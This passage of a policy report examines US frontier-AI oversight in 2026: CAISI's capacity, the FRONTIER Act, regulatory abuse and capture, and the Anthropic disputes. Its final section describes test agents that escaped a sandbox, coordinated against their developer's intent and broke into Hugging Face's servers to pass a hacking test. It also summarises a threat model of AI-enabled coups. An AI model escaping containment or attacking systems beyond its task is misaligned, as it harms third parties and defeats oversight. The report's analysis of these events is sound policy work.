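CAISI has also used a private partner to prepare tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released 600 chemistry questions developed with the center. The questions concern work that could be useful or harmful. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the company tried them on about 30 frontier models. The models answered about half correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. The models often answered even when they recognized that a question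 could serve a harmful purpose.

The two partners announced their agreement in February 2025, so the first published test took about 20 months. In that time the leading developers replaced their best models more than once. This supports the sceptics' complaint about pace, although a good test can remain useful after the models it first measured have been replaced. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on the answers, and CAISI can use the same questions to test next year's models.

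Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. That stake is a weakness in the arrangement, and any private partnership may have a similar one. When a government lacks the staff to write its own tests, it has to rely on outside experts, and many of them may have ties to the companies it wants to test.

### Three sets of rules in 180 days

The FRONTIER Act would at first require a different kind of capacity. The House text gives the new Under Secretary for AI Security 180 days to issue rules on the minimum contents of developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of IVOs, and the changes to a model or framework that are large enough to trigger new duties. In the same period, the Under Secretary must open two confidential reporting channels, one for incidents and one for developers' summaries of catastrophic risk.

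If the bill becomes law on March 1, 2027, the rules are due on August 28. Suppose the office takes 60 days to draft its proposals and finishes on April 30. That would leave 30 days each for White House review of the drafts, public comment, revision and a final White House review. This schedule is fast, since the White House normally allows itself up to 90 days to review an important rule and agencies often give the public 60 days to comment.

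The bill does not estimate how many staff the office would need. The following figures assume that separate teams work on all the tasks at once and that the office writes the rules itself.

| Task | Technical staff | Lawyers and economists | Coordinators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework requirements | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| IVO licensing | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Criteria for modifications | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
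| Two secure reporting channels | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 3 | 23 |

This team would cost about $2.9 million for six months, assuming $250,000 a year per person for pay, benefits and office costs. The Commerce Department could afford that. Finding the people in time would be harder, because an average federal hire takes about 100 days. Someone whose recruitment began on March 1 would arrive around June 9, after the office should have published its proposals. Almost everyone on the first team would therefore have to come from within the government.

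The FRONTIER Act does little to help, because it creates the Under Secretary in a definition and gives the office no budget or special hiring powers. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes all nine sections, and none deals with funding or special hiring powers. H.R. 9363 would not fill the gap, because its $20 million is for a center that it bars from regulating. Trahan could still add money and staff in her revision of the FRONTIER Act.

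If the office missed its deadline, only parts of the act would take effect on time. Large developers would still have to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment, but without official minimum requirements they could decide how much detail to give. No developer would have to hire an IVO, because that duty begins only after the office has licensed one. The Secretary could issue emergency orders from the first day, but would get little technical advice from an office that was still hiring.

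Once the rules were in place, reading the paperwork would take few people. Suppose there were 12 large developers, five of them very large. In a year they would produce 48 summaries of internal risks, 12 compliance audits and at least 10 IVO reports. Suppose they also reported 50 incidents. If a reviewer spent one week on each summary and incident, two weeks on each audit and six on each IVO report, the total would be at least 182 weeks of work, or about four full-time jobs.

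Checking whether the IVOs were right would take many more staff. If 16 testers spent six weeks repeating the work behind each of the 10 reports, the office would need about 21 full-time testers, plus computing and access to the models. Congress could therefore create an office that read every report on time but could not tell whether the reports were right.

### Pay, fees and borrowed staff

The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. H.R. 9363 would let the Secretary of Commerce pay up to 15 technical experts more than that, with a limit tied to the Vice President's official salary of about $290,000. Paying all 15 at the limit would cost about $4.4 million a year, more than a fifth of the bill's annual budget. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the 15-expert cap, then withdrew it.

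Frontier developers can offer senior researchers several times what a federal agency pays, often in shares that may rise further. No agency will attract these researchers through pay alone. The UK's AISI doesn't match the developers' pay, yet it has built a much larger staff than CAISI. People take such jobs partly because they expect governments to use their findings and partly because they want to work with other good researchers.

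CAISI has become harder to recommend to a recruit on those terms. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the center lost two directors in 2026, the second after only three months. A researcher who wants to publish cannot count on doing so. H.R. 9363 would help by including the director in White House discussions of AI policy and letting the center send assessments directly to the National Security Council. But the House Science Committee's text of the bill would also end the center's statutory authority after five years, and, according to Roll Call, the Great American AI Act draft would end it after three. Either limit would make recruiting harder, because few people leave a secure job for an office that may close within a few years.

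Fees from the industry could make the budget larger and steadier. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates. If five very large AI developers split an annual cost of $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million. The smallest of the five has annual revenue of about $1.7 billion, so it would pay a little over 1 percent of its revenue. Charging in proportion to revenue would lower its share.

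The FRONTIER Act allows fees only to cover the cost of its register of large developers. It also does not expressly let the office keep the money, and federal agencies must normally pay what they collect into the Treasury unless Congress says otherwise. The Great American AI Act draft would have charged IVOs and large developers for CAISI's wider work.

Fees can create a new dependence on the companies that pay them. An agency that collected a fee for each model it cleared would have a reason to clear more, and one that relied on five companies could lose a fifth of its budget if one failed. Congress can avoid the first problem with a fixed yearly charge that does not depend on the agency's decisions. A reserve fund would help cover the lost revenue if a company failed.

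Borrowing staff is faster than hiring them. The draft Great American AI Act would have let a shared testing program use the national laboratories' staff and equipment, but on a "reimbursable basis" unless the Secretary of Commerce waived the charge. CAISI would have had to pay for most of what it borrowed, so borrowing also depends on the budget. The BRIDGE AI Act, a bill from November, takes a similar approach. According to ExecutiveGov, it would have CISA, the cybersecurity agency, run a pilot program to bring in specialists from laboratories, universities and companies.

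The law also limits what outsiders may do. The Great American AI Act draft would have required every temporary fellow, consultant or contractor on AI work to certify that they would not perform "inherently governmental functions", meaning decisions that only officials may make. A professor on loan could test whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent, but a federal employee would have to decide whether to revoke an IVO's license. The rule would prevent a company's former staff from making decisions about their old employer while on loan to the government. An agency would therefore still need permanent staff.

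### Private assessors and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FRONTIER Act addresses the shortage of officials mainly by giving most of the technical work to IVOs. Similarly, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never employed enough engineers to check every part of every new airliner, so it has long authorized people outside the government to check some parts on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing did this through a unit of its own employees, whom it chose and paid but who acted for the FAA.

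The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft included new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down without any action by the pilots, based on a reading from a single sensor. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Several investigations then examined how the software had passed certification. One, by an international panel of aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing had described different parts of the system to separate groups of officials, who did not share what they were told. The FAA office that oversaw the Boeing unit had about 45 people, and the unit had about 1,500.

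Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful late in the aircraft's development. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the company had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. Some of the FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but important certification engineers did not. The House Transportation Committee also found evidence of pressure inside the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

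Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that kept delegation but added safeguards. The law required the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who would act on its behalf, restricted the delegation of new safety-critical features until the agency had reviewed them, and set penalties for managers who interfered with these employees. But in February 2024 an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's structure still left room for retaliation against them, for example through decisions about their pay.

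IVOs would be outside companies with no ties to the AI industry, so they would be more independent than the Boeing unit. The Under Secretary could form expert panels to advise on IVO licenses, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and how independent they were. These safeguards would protect against the kind of pressure Boeing's employees faced better than the FAA's system did, although a developer would still choose its own IVO and could switch to another.

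They do less to prevent ignorance like the FAA's. The FAA had nearly 60 years of experience with airliners and still lost track of one important change. A new AI office would have almost no experience and would receive its information through developers, auditors, IVOs and the IVOs' subcontractors. The late change to MCAS is especially relevant because developers keep modifying models after an assessment. An IVO must report within seven days if it determines that new information invalidates its earlier finding. But under the bill, the developer gives the IVO access "upon request", and an IVO cannot ask about a change it has not heard of. Developers must publicly announce substantial modifications when they deploy them, so the gap is widest for models that they use only internally.

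The FAA could also have its own pilots fly the aircraft, a check that the FRONTIER Act does not give the Under Secretary. The bill's verification rules would let the Under Secretary read an IVO's full report and supporting materials, and order another assessment to reproduce the result, but they reserve access to the developer's systems for the IVO. To test the model with federal staff, the office would have to ask CAISI, which would need the developer's consent. If Congress gave the office a right of access and five testers, they could recheck about two of the 10 IVO reports in a year at the full effort assumed above, or nearly all of them at a quarter of that effort.

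## Whether concentrated authority would be abused or captured

An agency that can judge and halt a frontier model can also ruin or favor the company that made it. Critics of federal authority fear that officials would use this power against companies they dislike, or to get AI for themselves on their own terms. They also fear that the largest developers would gain influence over the agency, then use its rules to hold back smaller rivals or keep the rules weak. Protecting against the first danger can make the second worse, because a regulator that needs many approvals before it acts is harder for a president to misuse but easier for a rich company to stall.

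### How officials could abuse the power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the most far-reaching version of the fear that concentrated authority would be abused in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought. Anyone who has seized a country illegally has needed help from many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who could refuse. The report argues that advanced AI could eventually do much of their work, so leaders who controlled the AI would no longer need them. A small group could then take power if the AI systems were loyal to it, or if it alone had access to the most capable ones.

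This is an argument against a federal power to halt models only if officials who can block a model can also bargain over who gets it. The FRONTIER Act lets an emergency order bar particular uses or customers. A Secretary of Commerce could keep a model from the public while intelligence agencies went on using it, or could privately offer to lift an order if the developer dropped its limits on using the model for surveillance.

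Davidson and colleagues worry about the heads of AI companies as well as heads of state. If nobody outside a company inspects its models, its leaders could secretly train one to serve them. This research therefore supports dividing control over AI among several institutions rather than leaving it all with the developers.

A more ordinary fear is that officials would show favoritism. A developer starts losing money as soon as its model is halted, and the technical case for halting it is hard to dispute quickly. Developers therefore have a reason to please officials before any order is issued. The threat of an order may be enough to change a company's behavior, and it leaves a court nothing to review.

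### Five decisions in 2026

The federal government made five decisions in 2026 that bear on these fears.

| Decision | Legal basis | Who decided | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, March 3 | Two procurement laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | A federal court in California rejected the first designation; an appeals court in Washington upheld the second |
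| Removal of CAISI's director, Collin Burns, in April | No statute protects the director | The White House | Chris Fall took over, then resigned in July |
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable, June 12 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and an export regulation | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30 |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26 | None made public | OpenAI, at the government's request | Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch |
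| Halt to CAISI's published assessments, June | None made public | The administration; press reports name no official | Members of Congress asked for an explanation in August |

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In the fall of 2025 it told the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and most of the facts are undisputed.

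On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply its models without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. The threat to use the Act is the clearest evidence from 2026 that officials may try to obtain AI on their own terms.

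Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred any company that does business with the military from dealing commercially with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban. Agencies began to comply with Trump's instruction within days, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress designed to be independent. Choosing software is a much smaller matter than regulating a company, but the two commissions' compliance suggests that an agency's formal independence may give little protection to a company the president has publicly attacked.

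Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. She also found that the company did not fall under section 3252, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's case rested on a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael had himself been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, and is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

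The memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has deployed it, and the government dropped the claim. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on September 25 under the other procurement law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the two judges in the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. They held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply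 chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent, which argued that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Kevin Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had itself described the threats it had in mind.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It says a supplier that can withhold critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. That risk is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it could do, but it does not explain why a contractor with no military use for Claude should have had to stop dealing with Anthropic.

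The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of defense contracts, though other agencies may buy them. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the administration opposed the request, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

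If the ruling stands, it could affect safety law as well as procurement. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could apply the same reasoning to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. If a developer promises in its safety framework that a model will refuse certain tasks, the Pentagon could treat that refusal as a supply-chain risk.

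### Control over the government's own testers

Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to lead CAISI, but lost the job four days after starting. The reason for his removal is less certain, but SecureWorld reports that White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. A director's ties to a company the office tests are a legitimate concern. But the White House could have raised that concern before letting him take the job, and it removed him a few weeks after the Pentagon's designation, so hostility to the company is a plausible part of the explanation.

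Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department also removed, without explanation, the part of its website describing CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer and the Associated Press both report the halt to CAISI's assessments in June, but Transformer cites no source. The lack of reports on American models matters most for the export controls of the same month, because outsiders cannot compare the government's decision with its testers' findings.

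### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Lutnick imposed the controls through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. He relied on an export regulation and on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The letter covered every foreign national anywhere, including those Anthropic employed. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on access to AI models unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone (Hoefer, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, 2026).

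The government gave two reasons. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that the letter, which Reuters obtained, warned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites an unnamed senior official who instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. Both reasons could be true, but they call for different remedies. Anthropic could fix a flaw in its safeguards, whereas a fear of foreign spies might justify keeping the models from foreigners for years.

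Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require a review (S&P Global, 2026). What happened in private is less certain. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

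Commerce first allowed a release to selected partners. On June 30 Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Two weeks after officials restricted Anthropic's models, they asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, though OpenAI had no comparable public quarrel with the administration. This suggests that they were worried about what the models could do. It weakens the suspicion, natural after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic a few months earlier, that they were punishing the company again. Still, Anthropic got an order that closed its models to everyone for 18 days, while OpenAI agreed to a request and reportedly had clearance for a broad launch 12 days after its limited release. Sam Altman confirmed the request, but the government has published no finding that would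 explain it.

### Two readings of the record

People who distrust federal power can argue that 2026 shows how officials use whatever law they have. Section 3252 included a definition and required written findings and notice to Congress, but Hegseth announced the result before completing the paperwork. On this view, the FRONTIER Act would give the same kind of official a power better suited to use against AI companies, and courts might read its loose definition of "imminent" as generously as the D.C. Circuit read the procurement law.

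The other reading is that officials improvised because no law specified when or how they could stop a dangerous model. Anthropic took this view even while its models were offline. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, and the Foundation for American Innovation, which has praised it, joined a brief for Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

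The Pentagon case fits the first reading better, because a statute already set out a procedure. The export controls fit the second, because export law had no test Lutnick could use to decide when a model was too dangerous to release, and no list of repairs Anthropic could make to end the restriction.

Officials would keep the powers they used in 2026 if the FRONTIER Act failed. Passing it would stop them from using export controls to impose restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, but would leave the procurement laws unchanged. The Pentagon could still designate a developer a supply-chain risk for refusing a contract term, so a Congress worried about retaliation would have to amend those laws too.

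### Testing the safeguards against the June order

Members of Congress and outside groups have proposed several ways to restrain federal power over AI models. The table applies six safeguards to the Mythos and Fable controls. The delays in it are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | What it would have changed in June | Delay before an urgent order |
|---|---|---|
| Written findings | The government would have had to commit itself to one explanation | Hours to two days |
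| Expiry after 45 days | Nothing, since the controls ended after 18 days | None |
| A judge's prior approval | Lutnick would have needed to show evidence before the models went offline | Hours to several days |
| Senate confirmation of the decision-maker | Nothing, since the Senate had confirmed Lutnick | None, but a vacancy can last months |
| Publication of the order | Other developers could have learned what to fix | None, if officials publish afterwards |
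| Inspector general's review | A later account of who influenced the decision | None |

A requirement to make written findings is easy to satisfy on paper. Section 3252 required Hegseth to state that no less intrusive measure would work, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He signed the statement and sent six identical letters to congressional committees, none of which discussed an alternative. The requirement did not stop the designation, but Lin cited its breach as one of her grounds for ruling against him almost six months later. In June, a similar duty would have made Lutnick explain why he could not start with access for selected partners, which his department allowed later that month.

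A finding is also more likely to be right if the company can respond to it first. Lin concluded that the Pentagon's memo was based on a misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic could easily have corrected. Even one day's notice in June would have let Anthropic explain that an order aimed at foreigners would cut off Americans too. But a dangerous model would stay online during that day, which is why the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary skip this step in an emergency.

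Court review that begins after a restriction takes effect comes too late if the restriction is short. In the Pentagon case, Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued. If Anthropic had sued on the day of the export order and a judge had ruled as quickly, the ruling would have come on June 29, one day before Lutnick lifted the controls. This supports Anthropic's proposal that officials should have to persuade a judge before they halt a model.

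How much that would help depends on the judge. In March, Lin wrote that if the military doubted Anthropic, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and gave more weight to the military's needs during a conflict, according to the Clearinghouse. Judges who are that deferential might have approved the June order within a day. The FRONTIER Act would send challenges to the courts in Washington, so its safeguards would depend more on the D.C. Circuit's attitude than on Lin's.

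An expiry date would have mattered much more in the Pentagon case. The designation has no end date, but a 45-day limit starting on March 3 would have ended it on April 17 unless Hegseth had justified a new designation. An expiry date also lets a company refuse an improper demand and wait for the order to lapse, when it might have to give in to an indefinite one. The danger is that if officials miss a deadline, a model could come back online before anyone has fixed it.

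Senate confirmation does little to restrain an official who is carrying out the president's wishes. The Senate had confirmed both Lutnick and Hegseth. Confirmation might have helped Burns more, since a president would find it embarrassing to dismiss a director four days after winning a Senate vote for him. But the president could still dismiss him and appoint an acting replacement.

The government had not published the June order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* analyzed it. A public version, without details that would help attackers, would have shown other developers what the government considered unacceptable and let outsiders check whether later orders treated companies alike. There was no order to publish for GPT-5.6. A statute that regulates only formal orders could encourage officials to make private requests instead, so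 Congress would need to require officials to record and disclose those requests too.

An inspector general, a department's internal watchdog, could interview officials and read their emails. That could settle questions about the June decision whose answers now depend on anonymous accounts, though probably not for months. But inspectors general are vulnerable to dismissal, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

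### How developers could capture the regulator

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) makes the classic argument for the second fear. A rule can be worth a great deal to a few companies while costing each member of the public very little, so the companies have more reason to organize and lobby. Officials need political support, which the companies can supply. Stigler concluded that industries often obtain the regulation they want, including rules that keep new competitors out.

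AI makes the risk of capture worse because the developers have most of the expertise. Under OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law, CAISI and the companies it tests would jointly develop the tests for dangers such as loss of control. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that an agency that keeps revising its own standards is continuously open to influence from the most technically capable party. SecureWorld sees a similar problem in CAISI's existing agreements because participating companies help define what "safe AI" means.

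Khan also describes audits and tests before release as a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches when it begins to build frontier models. Large companies can easily pay for them. Whether these requirements protect large companies from competition depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for the tests. Khan's main remedy for capture is ordinary rulemaking, which lets smaller rivals and safety groups object before a rule takes effect. But changing a test this way could take months, and developers may release new models in the meantime.

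Capture can also leave a regulator weak. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stress some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen said companies shape policy through agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems lawmakers discuss. The interviews record what these experts feared but don't measure how often capture happens.

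### What the bills and the lobbying show

The revenue thresholds count against the idea that large developers designed the FRONTIER Act to burden small ones. Only large developers need frameworks and annual audits, and only the very largest must hire an IVO. Startups and most university laboratories are therefore exempt from the bill's most expensive duties, as are well-funded laboratories that sell little or nothing.

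Compliance costs are still a barrier to entry at the lower threshold, which is $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A company that has just crossed it has averaged about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million in AI spending. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would exceed the company's revenue and equal 6 percent of its AI spending. For a company that spends $30 billion a year, it would be less than 0.1 percent. The $20 million is an assumption, and real costs could be much lower for a company with only one or two models.

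The largest companies could also lobby over the thresholds, since officials may raise them but not lower them. A developer that wanted to escape assessment by an IVO could press the Under Secretary to raise the upper threshold above its own revenue.

Several other provisions of the July bill favor large developers, who may choose their own IVO and ignore its advice without penalty. The fines do not grow with a company's size, and the limits on state law have no end date. But a company can benefit from a provision it did not ask for. Federal lobbying reports list the bills lobbyists worked on and how much their clients spent, but not which provisions the clients wanted. The companies' public proposals are more informative about what they wanted.

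OpenAI and Anthropic both want Congress to displace some state laws on frontier AI, and the July bill does so. They disagree about the power to stop a release. Khan notes that under OpenAI's plan the evaluator could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the tests ran past a deadline. Anthropic would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests. This disagreement makes regulatory capture harder than it would be if the leading developers wanted the same things from a regulator.

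Their political spending is divided too. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI rules, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, some from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic said it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The wider industry is also split. Two software trade groups supported the June draft of the Great American AI Act, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that other industry groups opposed it.

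There is better evidence that companies influenced the White House. The review period in the June executive order fell from 90 days to 30 after some in the industry had wanted 14. The change was in the direction the companies wanted, but that doesn't prove lobbying caused it, since Trump also cited competition with China.

Federal authority would be both captured and abused if a developer persuaded officials to halt a competitor's model. Transformer lists "several business leaders," whom it does not name, among the people with access to the president who took part in the struggle over Mythos and Fable. A rival might gain from government action against a competitor. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic in February. That timing does not show that OpenAI sought the designation, and some of its employees filed a brief in support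 of Anthropic.

Congress could make this kind of influence easier to detect by requiring officials who plan to restrict a developer's models to first disclose any contact with its competitors. The Federal Communications Commission already makes companies file public summaries of many private meetings about its pending decisions. In an emergency, officials could disclose the contact a few days after issuing the order, to avoid delaying it.

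## How each design would have met the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

In June, the government used export controls to stop two models and explained little. A month later it faced the opposite problem when AI models harmed another company and no federal official had a clear power to intervene.

Between July 11 and July 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. The agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Although nobody had told them to break into Hugging Face, they got out of the test environment and looked for information that would help them pass.

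OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

### Who knew, and what they could do

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to investigate their systems, and on July 20 they linked OpenAI's agents to the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on July 21, eight days after the breach ended.

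Any agency could therefore have known of the intrusion by July 16 and of OpenAI's role by July 21. It is unclear whether officials heard sooner. The account of the initial response in OpenAI's technical report describes contacts with affected companies, outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. It mentions no government agency, though that does not rule out a private call. Whoever heard had limited options under existing law:

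- CISA, the cybersecurity agency, could help Hugging Face and warn other companies, but could not order OpenAI to stop a test.
- CAISI could ask to examine the models under its agreement with OpenAI, and the company could refuse.
- The Justice Department could investigate a computer crime, but would need to find a person with the required intent.
- The Commerce Department could try export controls again, but keeping foreign nationals away from a model does not stop a company from testing it.
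- California's Office of Emergency Services could receive an incident report. State law keeps these reports confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). On September 30, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the FTC had started before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach cannot have prompted that inquiry. Both investigations can seek documents and testimony, but neither can quickly halt a model.

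### Four facts that decide which laws apply

The model that did most of the damage was unreleased. OpenAI describes it as an internal-only research prototype that it never intended to sell. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model that OpenAI did sell, also took part, but with reduced safeguards.

The activity began in a test. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some protections to measure how well the models could hack.

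The breach harmed a third party. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other companies' services.

The damage was far below the main bills' threshold for catastrophe. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports any injury, or any loss approaching $1 billion.

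### Six designs side by side

The table assumes that each measure was fully in force in July, though only California's law and the June order existed then. Its deadlines run from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach.

| Design | Was the research model covered? | Report due | Who could have ordered a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | No, because its voluntary reviews precede a release | None | Nobody |
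| FRONTIER Act | Probably | July 23, to the Under Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Commerce, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| S. 2938 | Probably | No fixed date; information on the Energy Department's request | Nobody |
| American AI Security Act | No, because OpenAI did not plan to release it | None before a planned release | Nobody |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | August 4, to Homeland Security, if the act applied | The Secretary of Homeland Security, if the act applied |
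| California's SB 53 | Probably | August 4, to the Office of Emergency Services, if the incident qualified | Nobody |

The FRONTIER Act, S. 2938 and SB 53 all use a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no computing figure for either, so it cannot be confirmed that the research model meets the threshold.

### Designs that wait for a release

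The June order would have changed little even if the agencies had finished its framework before the breach. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes classified tests for identifying a "covered frontier model", and the research model might well have scored high enough to count as one. But OpenAI would have had to submit the model voluntarily, and the process is for preparing models for release. CAISI's own agreements also focus on preparing models for release, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

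Such a system can miss what happens in tests of other models. While OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, it was also testing the research model, which it later called even more capable. On July 8, the day Axios reported that GPT-5.6 had been cleared, agents in the new round of tests reached the internet.

The American AI Security Act would make review mandatory but would still tie it to release. The NSA would have examined GPT-5.6 before customers got it, and might have learned how well the model could hack. But the Act would not have prompted the NSA to examine the research model, or to check whether OpenAI's test environment could contain it.

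S. 2938 comes closer because its duties begin when a developer prepares to train a model. The Energy Department could have demanded the research model months before July and tested it for loss of control, which would have been the earliest chance for any government to discover the problem. But its testers would have had to choose this model out of everything OpenAI was training, then reproduce behavior that involved hundreds of agents working together. Testing one copy at a time might have revealed nothing unusual. If the testers had found the danger, they could have warned OpenAI but not stopped its internal tests.

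### When the FRONTIER Act's clock would have started

The FRONTIER Act handles this incident better than the other proposals because it covers internal use. It requires a developer to report "loss of control" of a frontier model, with no exemption for loss of control during a test. It exempts some deception during tests, but only when the test was designed to elicit it.

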